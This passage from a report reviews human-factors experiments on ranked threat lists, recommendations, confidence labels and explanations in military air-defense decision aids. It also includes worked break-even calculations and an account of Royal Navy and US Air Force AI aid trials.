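When the advice was right, participants chose more accurately with the ranked lists and the single recommendation than with the unranked list. The single recommendation helped most and the full ranked list helped least. Reliable rankings and recommendations also helped participants decide significantly faster.

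When a computer that was generally 80 percent reliable gave wrong advice, accuracy fell drastically with the full ranked list, the short list and the single recommendation, but not with the unranked list. The difference was smaller at 60 percent reliability.

The full ranked list contained every possible pairing, so the right answer was on the screen even when the computer put a wrong one first. Participants still made many more mistakes when that happened, so showing the alternatives evidently isn't enough to make people choose them.

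Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that in high-risk work, designers should keep decision automation at a moderate level that leaves room for the operator's judgment. The experiment gives only weak support for that advice. All three forms of decision automation did serious harm when wrong, and the most automated form helped most when right. On accuracy alone, a designer who had already decided to recommend something might as well recommend a single pairing. But with only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in harm between the three forms. An air-defense crew facing several attackers also needs more than one recommended pairing.

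### Why a more reliable aid can mislead people more

Wrong advice did more damage when the computer was right more often. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain that people rely more on an aid that rarely fails, so they are less likely to question it when it is wrong.

That doesn't make the more reliable aid worse overall. Suppose people choose correctly 95 percent of the time when either aid is right. When the aid is wrong, they choose correctly 40 percent of the time if it is usually reliable and 60 percent of the time if it often fails. These figures are invented. Overall accuracy is then

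0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84 with the 80 percent aid

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81 with the 60 percent aid

People are worse at catching the better aid's errors, but there are half as many errors to catch.

### Was it the order or the missing data?

The displays differed in more than their order. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give two reasons why information automation did less harm: participants had to judge the value of each option themselves, and the display didn't hide the raw data. If the ranked list left out the distances that the unranked list showed, participants had less evidence to catch mistakes with. In that case, part of the harm came from the missing data, and a designer could avoid that part by ranking the options and keeping the data on the screen.

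It is also unclear what counted as an error in the unranked list, which contained no recommendation. Presumably some of its data were wrong. One false distance among many figures might mislead people less than a wrong item at the top of a ranked list, even if they trusted both lists equally.

A cleaner experiment would change only the order of the items. One group of officers would see the five invented tracks from the first section sorted by threat rating, and another would see them sorted by track number. Both groups would see each track's range, altitude, speed, direction and identification reply. The researchers would put the wrong track first in a known share of cases.

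Fingerprint examiners spent longer on whichever print came first, and officers using a list sorted by track number might likewise give track 7101 extra attention just because it is at the top. Shuffling the rows for a third group would show how much of the effect comes from position and how much from knowing that the computer chose the order.

### Status displays and recommendations

Arguments about ranking often cite two earlier experiments, although neither used a ranked list. Both compared status displays, which describe a situation, with displays that recommend a conclusion or action.

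In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants in an air-defense task identify targets and decide whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave either information about a target's status or a recommended identification. The aid's errors did more harm when it gave recommendations.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots in simulated landing approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display that showed them what to do, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared, and whether the autopilot was on.

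Both status and command displays helped pilots when they were accurate. Pilots using inaccurate displays did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is certain to be perfectly reliable.

As in the study by Rovira and colleagues, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. But these results can't show what happens when a person sees several options in a computed order. A pilot who doubts a command has to work out an alternative, while an officer who doubts the top track can look at the next one on the list.

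The icing experiment also shows that information automation can harm performance. Pilots with an inaccurate status display did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they had no recommendation to follow. An unranked list built from the same faulty sensor data as a ranked one could also mislead a crew.

### Choosing between two vehicles

The strongest recent evidence for recommendations comes from Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They asked 142 students at the University of Western Australia to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) for each of 120 missions.

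For each mission, the students had 60 seconds to compare how quickly each vehicle could arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use, and then choose. The importance of each factor varied by mission. In one, arrival time and discoverability counted for 45 percent each and fuel for 10 percent. Students also had to adjust the figures for obstacles such as traffic, but only when they lay on a vehicle's path.

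Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The screen showed the recommended vehicle larger than the other, with a yellow outline. The recommendation was right on 82.5 percent of missions, though the researchers told the students only that the system was highly reliable but not perfect.

Recommending one of the two vehicles in effect produced a ranked list, because both stayed on the screen. This makes the experiment more relevant than those on status and command displays. However, a student who rejected the top vehicle had only one alternative, while an officer who rejects the top track may have dozens.

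| Measure | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments of whether the system's information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 61.5 | 58.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Recommendations made no significant difference to how hard the students found the work.

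Students were right 85 percent of the time without recommendations and 89 percent of the time with them. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right only 82.5 percent of the time, so to reach 89 percent they must have rejected more than a third of the bad ones, even if they accepted every good one. An aid can therefore help people who are more accurate than it is, if they catch enough of its mistakes.

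The evidence against recommendations in this experiment concerns the third row of the table. Two thirds of the students saw graphs of the system's calculations, some of which contained errors. After choosing a vehicle, these students had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate. They were slightly better at this without a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people look harder at information when they have to choose for themselves.

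The difference was about one judgment in 100, which is small next to the gain of four correct choices in 100. But people's checking may decline more in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. The students knew they would have to judge the information after every mission, so they had a reason to check it even when they had a recommendation. They also learned at once whether their choice and the recommendation were correct, whereas an air-defense crew may never find out whether the track at the top of its list was the most dangerous.

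The saving of 1.3 seconds, or about 7 percent, is also modest, because ranking two items can't save much searching. In a list of 100 tracks, where an officer might otherwise need minutes to find the urgent one, ranking could save far more time.

### Dimming the less dangerous tracks

Threat scores can direct a crew's attention without a list. In the experiment by St. John and colleagues, Navy users responded to threatening aircraft 25 percent faster when the computer dimmed the less threatening ones than with an ordinary display. The benefit was especially large for threats in more peripheral locations, which users might otherwise have noticed late. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed display.

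Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the participants considered significant threats. They distrusted the computer's assessments and spot-checked them, which St. John and colleagues considered appropriate. They responded sooner and still seem to have made their own judgments. This is the most encouraging result for computed threat scores because the participants were experienced Navy personnel doing an air-defense task.

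The effect on judgments may have been small because the computer's assessments mostly matched what the users would have thought anyway, which left little risk of misleading them. The result would be more reassuring if the computer had often dimmed dangerous aircraft and the users had caught the mistakes.

With the five invented tracks, the display might dim 7101 and 7104, which are moving away, and leave 7102, 7103 and 7105 bright. The filtered list kept the same three tracks, but with dimming an officer can still see the other two and notice if one turns back. Dimming also leaves every symbol in its place on the map, so it avoids rows swapping just as an officer tries to select one.

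However, dimming doesn't show which of the bright tracks to look at first. This hardly matters with three bright tracks, but with 30 the officer faces much the same problem as before, and a ranked list might save more time. A track whose score hovers around the cutoff could also brighten and fade repeatedly. St. John and colleagues compared dimming with an ordinary display, not with a ranked list, so their experiment can't show whether dimming is faster or safer than ranking.

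A designer could dim low-scoring tracks on the map and rank only the bright ones. That would shorten the list, but one wrong score could then both dim an attacker and remove it from the list.

### How often the top item has to be right

Extending the earlier calculation for the Tomahawk aid gives the point at which a ranking starts to pay. Let U be the accuracy of officers with an unranked list, R their accuracy when a ranked list has the right item on top, and W their accuracy when it has the wrong one. If the top item is right with probability r, accuracy with the ranked list is

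rR + (1 − r)W

This is greater than U when

r > (U − W) / (R − W)

Suppose that officers choose correctly 80 percent of the time with the unranked list, 95 percent of the time with a right item on top, and 40 percent of the time with a wrong one. These figures are invented, like the rest in this section's calculations. The break-even point is

(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.727

The ranked list gives better overall accuracy than the unranked list only if its top item is right more than about 73 percent of the time. Overall accuracy would be 73 percent if the top item were right 60 percent of the time and 89.5 percent if it were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the unranked list.

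Changing one assumption at a time can move the break-even point a long way.

| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Officers catch more of the list's errors (W = 0.60) | 57% |
| Officers catch fewer of its errors (W = 0.20) | 80% |
| A right top item helps less (R = 0.85) | 89% |
| Officers are better without ranking (U = 0.90) | 91% |

The last row suggests that a ranking may help a new crew but hurt an expert one, if expertise improves officers' unaided choices but not their ability to catch the list's errors. Training officers to spot wrong rankings could make a mediocre ranking worth having. Improving the algorithm would also help, but officers might then trust it more and catch fewer errors, losing some of the gain, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

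For a fair comparison, U should be measured with an unranked list that has the same tracks and information as the ranked one. Designers also have to decide what counts as right. A list that met Rummel's standard, with the top tracks within a place or two of their proper rank, could still have the wrong track first every time, which would make r zero.

The value of r may also be highest when the crew least needs help. Suppose the list is right 90 percent of the time in routine traffic and 50 percent of the time in an attack by an enemy who knows how to look harmless. If 95 percent of the test cases are routine, the list will be right in 88 percent of the tests, well above the break-even point. In the attack, officers using it would choose correctly only 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent without it. Their accuracy without the ranking would probably fall too, since the enemy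 would also be deceiving them. A navy that wants to know whether a ranking helps in battle therefore has to test it on difficult attacks and report those results separately.

### When there is less time

Time pressure could move the break-even point in either direction. An officer without a ranking may not reach the dangerous track in time, which lowers U and favors the ranked list. But an officer with a ranking may have no time to check it, which lowers W and favors the unranked list.

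Suppose that halving the available time lowers R from 95 to 92 percent and W from 40 to 30 percent. U falls further, from 80 to 60 percent, because officers can no longer search the whole list. The break-even point drops to 48 percent, so even a fairly poor ranking would be better than none.

Now suppose that officers can still search most of the unranked list, so U falls only to 75 percent. R stays at 95 percent, but W falls to 10 percent because hardly anyone has time to check a wrong ranking. The break-even point rises to 76 percent.

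The first case seems more likely when there are many tracks and the second when there are few. With five tracks, an officer can compare them all quickly, so a ranking saves little time. With 100, no officer can read everything before a fast missile arrives. The experiments described here don't provide the figures needed to say at what number of tracks the first case becomes more likely than the second. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, say that time pressure may make people use decision aids less accurately. That alone doesn't favor the unranked list, because people with no aid may get worse by even more.

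In the Tomahawk planning experiment, participants used the computer more often after their orders changed late in the task. If officers behave the same way, they will rely more on a ranking when they have less time to check it.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far, every mistake has counted the same, but in air defense one mistake may waste a few seconds and another may kill everyone aboard an airliner. A ranked list that reduces mistakes overall can still do more harm if it increases the number of serious ones.

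Consider 100 decisions with a list whose top item is right 80 percent of the time. With the original figures, officers make 20 mistakes without the ranking and 16 with it. Suppose the mistakes divide like this:

| Mistake | Without ranking | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless delay | 12 | 10 |
| Missed attacker | 6 | 2 |
| Shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

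The ranking helps officers find attackers sooner, but its errors also lead them to fire at two more friendly or civilian aircraft. Let a harmless delay cost 1, a missed attacker M, and a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft F. The ranked list has the lower total cost when

10 + 2M + 4F < 12 + 6M + 2F

which simplifies to F < 2M + 1. In other words, the ranking is worth using unless firing at the wrong aircraft is more than about twice as bad as missing an attacker.

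If the attackers are antiship missiles that could sink the ship, M and F might both be 100. The mistakes would then total 812 without the ranking and 610 with it. If the attackers are small drones that would do little damage, M might be only 10, and the totals would be 272 without the ranking and 430 with it. The same list, with the same accuracy, would be better than an unranked one against the missiles but worse against the drones.

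One response is to change the display with the situation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo favor adaptive automation, which varies the kind and amount of help during an operation. A critical event, a decline in the operator's performance, or a physiological measurement could trigger the change. A combat system might show an unranked list in quiet periods and start ranking when more than ten tracks are closing on the ship.

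They acknowledge other researchers' objection that such changes can make a system less predictable. With a threat list, for example, an officer who glances at the top line has to know whether the track is there because the computer rated it most dangerous or because it has the lowest track number. The display would have to make the reason obvious, and the crew would need practice with both versions.

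## Does it help to show a probability, a confidence level or the reasons?

Showing people how confident a system is usually changes how they act, but it has seldom made their decisions more accurate. Showing the reasons for the system's advice has worked better, mainly because people then accept more of the advice that is right. Neither has reliably helped people reject wrong advice, and the main worry with a ranked threat list is that they will accept it when it is wrong. Few of the experiments involved air defense, and many of the participants were students.

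### Uncertain about what?

In the first section's example, track 7105 headed the list, marked "55% sure". An officer could interpret that figure in several ways.

| What the display shows | Example for track 7105 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the sensor data | Altitude 3,000 feet, give or take 500 |
| Uncertainty in the classification | 70% fighter, 30% airliner |
| Confidence in the recommendation | 55% sure that High is the right rating |
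| Reasons for the recommendation | No identification reply, low, closing at 420 knots |

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, classifies uncertainty by the stage at which it arises. Some comes from the sensors, some from the software that processes and combines their data, and some from the display, for example when it merges several nearby objects into one symbol to reduce clutter.

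A system's estimates of a track's altitude, identity and priority can have different levels of certainty. Radar might measure 7105's altitude to within 100 feet while the software can't distinguish a fighter from an airliner. Or the software might be unable to identify which of two antiship missiles it is tracking, but the track would still almost certainly belong at the top of the list because either missile could sink the ship. An officer who sees a confidence figure for only one of these estimates may wrongly assume that it applies to the others.

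### Operators who saw how good the sensor data were

The experiment closest to a threat list is reported in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro et al., 2014). In an air-defense task, 22 experienced air traffic operators had 119 targets to identify and prioritize. One group saw ordinary sensor data. The other also saw how accurate the data were. Line thickness showed the accuracy of readings such as altitude, a semi-transparent circle covered the area where the target might be, and a number from 0 to 1 gave the quality of the track.

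The operators who saw the uncertainty gave targets higher priorities and called more of them hostile or suspect. They needed fewer attempts to settle on an identity and took no longer. But they weren't significantly better at finding threats or avoiding false alarms, and they were no more confident in their decisions. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty.

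Assuming the worst may be sensible for a single track, but if an officer raises the priority of most tracks, their order hardly changes, which doesn't help the crew decide which to look at first. Calling more targets hostile could also put more friendly and civilian aircraft at risk. The experiment found no significant increase in false alarms, but with only 22 operators split between two groups, it could have missed one.

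The operators set the priorities themselves, so we don't know how they would have treated a computed ranking. An officer who saw a High rating based on poor radar data might become more cautious, as these operators did, or might discount the rating.

*Visually supported reasoning under uncertain conditions* (Riveiro, 2016) compared novice and expert air traffic operators and found that the experts were more confident in their decisions. None of the novices said that seeing the uncertainty had made them more confident.

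### Calibrated probabilities and the decision to fire

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system marks 100 ratings "90% sure" and another 100 "60% sure". If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct, the figures are calibrated. If only 70 of the first group are correct, the system is overconfident.

Calibration alone doesn't make a figure useful. A system that marked all 200 ratings "75% sure" would also be calibrated, since 150 of them are correct, but an officer couldn't use the figure to decide which ratings to check.

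Confidence ratings can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in battle. Suppose 95 percent of the "90% sure" ratings come from routine traffic, where 92 percent of them are correct, and the rest come from attacks, where only 50 percent are. Overall, 89.9 percent are correct, so the label looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it is far too confident during attacks. Designers also need to know which ratings were correct to check calibration, and this is often impossible for threats.

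With a calibrated probability that a track is hostile, an officer could in principle work out when to fire. Let p be that probability, M the cost of missing an attacker and F the cost of firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft. Ignoring the option of waiting for more information, firing has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (M + F)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10 percent if missing an attacker is nine times as bad as the other mistake. Putting the "55% sure" beside 7105 into this formula would give a meaningless answer, because that figure is the confidence in the rating, not the probability that the aircraft is an attacker.

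*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) tested how people use displayed probabilities in a missile-defense game. Players decided whether to destroy objects moving toward a city. Some of the objects were missiles, and others were birds or planes. One display showed each object's most likely identity as a solid icon. Another made the icon more or less transparent to show how uncertain the identity was, and a third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. A fourth let players switch between these displays. Some players also saw the probability as a number.

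Players who could see probabilities, in either form, fired when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing early protects the city but destroys more harmless planes, so whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of loss is. Players scored best when they could switch displays, and adding numbers made little difference. Switching may be harder in a real engagement, where an officer has other work to do.

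### Confidence labels change reliance

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment that tested confidence labels under favorable conditions. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, a task much like the one in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. The computer recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For 67 of the students, a label showed whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students that the labels meant a 90 or 60 percent chance of being right, and the recommendations were right about that often.

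When the computer's advice was labeled "somewhat" confident rather than "highly" confident, students accepted less of the right advice, rejected more of the wrong advice, took longer and found the work harder. The lower label made them less willing to agree, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Students who saw labels did no better overall than the 64 who didn't.

Even if students had responded sensibly to these labels, they would have made only slightly more correct choices. If they accepted "somewhat" advice five percentage points less often, then over 100 such missions they would reject three more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, a net loss of one correct choice. If they accepted "highly" advice five points more often, then over 100 such missions they would accept 4.5 more right recommendations and 0.5 more wrong ones, a net gain of four. The combined gain of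 three correct choices in 200 missions would be hard to detect.

The loss occurred because advice with a 60 percent chance of being right is still better than a coin toss, so without other evidence, the best response to both labels is to accept. The article contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft saw a graph of the system's current confidence. Those pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. In that experiment, high-confidence advice was right 89 percent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 percent, so rejecting low-confidence advice was usually the right choice.

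| Accuracy of advice | Accept everything | Accept only high-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 75% correct | 65% correct |
| 89% and 25% | 57% correct | 82% correct |

The table assumes that the two labels are equally common and that there are only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one. It shows why one experiment could find a benefit and the other could find none. It also shows the danger of a simple rule such as always rejecting low-confidence advice, which many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported doing, including when the advice was right.

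A label could also help by showing people where to check. In the vehicle experiment, the chance that the advice was wrong rose from 10 percent with the "highly" label to 40 percent with the "somewhat" label, which made a check about four times as valuable. The students slowed down when confidence was low, but the extra time didn't make them better at spotting errors. However, they had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do, so they could check every recommendation. An officer with 100 tracks can't check them all, and might gain more from a label that showed which ratings were doubtful. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, helped in earlier experiments where people had a second task.

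### Reasons help people accept good advice

The same students worked half of their missions with a fuller explanation. Bar graphs showed how the computer had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every obstacle included in the score. If the computer had left out a storm on one vehicle's route, the storm appeared on the map but not above the bar, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the two. To stop students from rejecting advice as soon as they saw any error, the researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions where the advice was right.

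With the graphs, students told right advice from wrong more accurately, decided faster and found the work slightly easier. They also trusted the system more. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from accepting more right advice, since they rejected no more of the wrong advice than without the graphs. The graphs therefore wouldn't address the fear that officers will follow a wrong ranking. They also made students more inclined to agree with advice in general. Some students may have taken a detailed explanation as a sign of careful work without comparing it with the map.

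Two experiments from IMPACT, a US military project on controlling several uninhabited vehicles, separately tested the effects of showing reasons and showing uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave participants a preferred plan and a backup plan for each mission, in effect a ranked list of two. The preferred plan was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. The Tomahawk experiment also included advice that was wrong because of outside information.

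Participants saw one of three versions in each block of missions:

- The basic version gave only the plans.
- The second added the reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed the importance of each factor.
- The third added uncertainty, by making parts of the graphics transparent and including statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

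Performance rose with the amount of information, and participants took no longer and reported no higher workload. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports results for missions where the preferred plan was right. Showing the reasons raised correct acceptance by 11 points, to 87 percent. Adding the uncertainty raised it to 89 percent, which was not a significant difference. These figures don't measure whether showing uncertainty helped participants reject a wrong plan, which is when a warning would matter most.

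The second IMPACT experiment, by Stowers and colleagues, started with the reasons and then added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted correct advice most often when they saw all three, but the published account gave no statistics for this result. They also rated the display less usable once it included uncertainty. In a separate experiment on routing a convoy, Wright and colleagues added the age of the report behind each suggestion. This seemed to make the suggestions more ambiguous, and it didn't improve decisions. People may not know how much to discount an hour-old report.

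Research on threat evaluation itself has mostly gathered operators' opinions. For *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues interviewed people who do this work about whether and how their systems should show uncertainty and reasons. Researchers can learn from interviews which explanations make sense to operators, but not which ones improve decisions. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Omodei and colleagues in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better.

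Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports tests with operators in several fields. It concludes that explaining a system's reasoning and performance can help operators make better decisions and trust the system to the right degree, but may also add to their work and slow their decisions. The vehicle experiments found no increase in workload or decision time. The displays may explain the difference, since a bar graph for two vehicles takes less time to read than the history of an aircraft's sensor readings.

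### Context as a check on wrong advice

Some information shows whether the advice can be trusted at the moment, rather than why it was given. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of showing such information to 17 participants who redirected reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors in a simulation. Participants worked by hand, with an aid that recommended plans, or with an aid that also showed the state of the factors affecting its reliability. The aids were right 80 percent of the time.

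When the advice was right, participants covered more of what they were supposed to watch than they did by hand. Wrong advice hurt performance, but less for participants who could see the context. This is one of the few results in which an annotation reduced the harm from wrong advice, although the experiment was small.

Unlike a confidence label, context may show an officer what to check because it identifies a cause of the uncertainty. For example, an officer who sees "identification equipment not working" instead of "55% sure" beside track 7105 knows that the missing reply means very little and that the crew needs another way to identify the aircraft. Such a warning might have helped the crew of USS Gettysburg, provided the system could detect the failure.

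### Words, percentages, bars and ranks

In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) tested different ways of showing confidence on 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students. Participants chose among three options in each of ten cockpit and six driving scenarios. A simulated expert system had assigned each option a probability of being the best. Participants saw these probabilities in one of four formats or not at all.

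| Format | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| Words (high, medium or low) | 10.0 seconds |
| Ranks (1, 2 or 3) | 12.3 seconds |
| No information | 12.9 seconds |
| Bars | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentages | 14.7 seconds |

People were significantly faster with words than with any other format or with nothing shown. The other formats did not differ significantly from showing nothing. The advantage of words fits air-defense officers' preference for verbal threat ratings.

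None of the formats changed which options people chose. This is surprising for the students in the cockpit scenarios, who knew nothing about air combat and could have copied the system's first choice. They missed the best option 42 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the pilots. Endsley and Kiris suspected that the students were guessing, but random guesses among three options would have missed the best one 67 percent of the time. The students presumably got some useful information from the pictures, even if they ignored the advice.

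In the experiment, numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 neither sped up decisions overall nor led more people to choose the best option. But three options are quick to compare, and the numbers appeared beside the options instead of determining their order. By design, the system's first choice was always the best option, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a wrong ranking.

The differences in time are less certain than they look. The analysis treated about 1,400 answers as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave up to 16. Someone who is slow in one scenario will probably be slow in the next, so these answers contain less information than the same number from different people would. With 90 people divided among five formats, a few fast readers in the group that saw words could account for some of its lead.

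Percentages may cause the most trouble when they are close together. Endsley and Kiris cite a 1990 experiment by Selcon, who found that showing the probabilities of several options sped up decisions only when the probabilities were clearly different. When they were similar, people took longer than they did with no probabilities at all. The slower decisions weren't necessarily worse. If two tracks have a 41 and a 40 percent chance of being the most dangerous, an officer should hesitate before treating the first as the obvious choice, and a plain ranked list would hide how close they are. But hesitating wastes time when both are missiles and the officer will have to engage both anyway.

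### Numbers and traffic lights on a ranked list

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested confidence annotations on a real ranked list, although the task was customer service. The study asked 104 people to answer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked by how well they fitted. Participants knew that the first reply was right 80 percent of the time. About half saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the others saw a traffic light.

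In two of the ten emails with AI support, the right reply was second on the list. The two formats had opposite effects for those two emails.

| | First reply (wrong) | Second reply (right) | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Email 9 | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In email 6, the red light probably steered some people away from the right reply. In email 9, both replies had a yellow light, so people had to decide from the text. One reply still had a clearly better number, and a third of the people who saw the numbers chose wrongly. Markus and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

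If they are right, the important choice was where to put the boundaries between colors. If the boundary for yellow had been set at 0.20 instead of somewhere above 0.24, the correct reply in email 6 would have had a yellow light too. High, Medium and Low ratings on a threat list have the same weakness, because two tracks with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only two emails had a wrong reply in first place, and they differed in difficulty as well as in their scores. The numbers group also did better on email 4, which the researchers could not explain. They tested nine emails separately, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests. Everyone saw some form of confidence information, so the experiment doesn't show whether either format was better than a plain ranked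 list. Still, most people rejected the top reply when it was wrong, which shows that ranking doesn't stop people from reading the alternatives when these are short and there is time.

### Showing where a contact might be

Graphics have the clearest advantage when the uncertainty is about position. A submarine that only listens can tell the direction of a sound but not its distance, so its officers must consider several possible locations. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, gave 16 experienced submarine officers either a verbal or a graphic description of the uncertainty. The graphic led to better estimates of distance, but only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modeled the conditions properly. It did not reliably change the officers' confidence.

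*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) followed this up with 15 submarine officers who had to decide when they knew a target's location well enough to fire a torpedo. One scenario showed them the possible locations on a map and related plots, and the other showed them a table of possible solutions with the recommended one at the top. Officers would have hit the target 80 percent of the time with the map and 62 percent with the table.

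Only the officers who taught subjects other than submarine tactics did better with the map. With it, they did nearly as well as the experts, who did equally well with either display. Perhaps experts can picture a map from a table of numbers, while others need to see one. The map also contained somewhat more information than the table, so its format may not explain the whole gain.

However, the published statistics are inconsistent. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each should produce 30 results, but Kirschenbaum and colleagues report 37 (27 hits and 10 misses). They also report a significant difference between the displays, but with 15 attempts per display, an ordinary chi-square test on hit rates of 80 and 62 percent gives a p-value of about .28, which is far from significant.

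Showing uncertainty on a map doesn't always help, either. In a helicopter-landing task described in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, marking it on a map of mountainous terrain had no effect on the accuracy of people's decisions. For a threat list, uncertainty about an aircraft's position is often a smaller problem than uncertainty about its identity. A circle around track 7105 could show that radar has placed it to within a mile, but the officer mainly needs to know whose aircraft it is.

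### What to put beside the top track

Confidence labels and displays of sensor uncertainty mainly make people more cautious about advice, or more suspicious of aircraft, without reliably making them better at judging which advice deserves caution or which aircraft deserve suspicion. Showing reasons and context seems more likely to improve decisions. For track 7105, this favors a short line such as "No identification reply, low, fast; friendly fighters due on this bearing" over a percentage. A designer who also wants to show confidence could use a word, which is probably quicker to read than a percentage, as long as it can't be mistaken for the threat rating.

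The line should be visible without a click. Endsley and Kiris describe a simulated flight experiment by Aretz and colleagues in which pilots performed worse when they had to request an expert system's advice, because asking took too much effort. When the advice appeared automatically, they performed better than with no advice. The Navy's proposed threat window required extra clicks to see the evidence. A list doesn't have room to explain 100 ratings at once, but it could show the evidence for and against the ratings of its first three or four tracks. Showing only reasons that support the ranking would probably make officers more willing to agree with it, even when it is wrong.

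## How are ranked lists used today, and what do guidelines say about them?

Several recent air-defense aids evaluate threats or recommend weapons, but public accounts seldom describe what the screen shows, so outsiders usually can't tell whether crews see a ranked list. The most direct guideline on ranked lists comes from an arms-control group, which accepts them only if people have enough time and attention to deliberate. A crew under missile attack may not have either.

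### Aids in trials and in service

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two AI aids against a live supersonic missile, on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, Startle gives live recommendations and alerts to sailors monitoring nearby aircraft and missiles, and Sycoiea evaluates threats and assigns weapons. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* adds that Sycoiea can do this for a single ship or a group of ships.

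The government release says Sycoiea identifies "the nearest threat and how best to deal with it". "Nearest" probably means most urgent. Taken literally, it would mean choosing track 7103 in the invented example from the first section, although 7105 would arrive sooner. The description fits a single recommendation at least as well as a ranked list, and the release doesn't specify what the crew must approve before a weapon fires.

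The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that Sycoiea helps crews identify missiles and choose a weapon faster than the most experienced operator could. Its only evidence from a user is a comment by a sailor on Lancaster, who said he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual. It gives no times or error counts. The crews knew that missiles were coming, so the exercise was a poor test of how they would handle ambiguous aircraft.

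Roke, Startle's developer, claims that Startle would prompt other systems to assess and confirm a potential threat, according to UKAuthority's *First use of Startle technology to create situational awareness in evaluating threats*. That would give the crew a second assessment of an alert, as long as both systems didn't depend on the same faulty data.

In the summer of 2025, a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 tested software that matches targets with weapons and the aircraft or other platforms that carry them. Seven teams wrote the software after watching crews do the job by hand. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

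Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the unaided crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. Claude gave the example of using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He didn't say how many options were bad or how many of those the crews caught.

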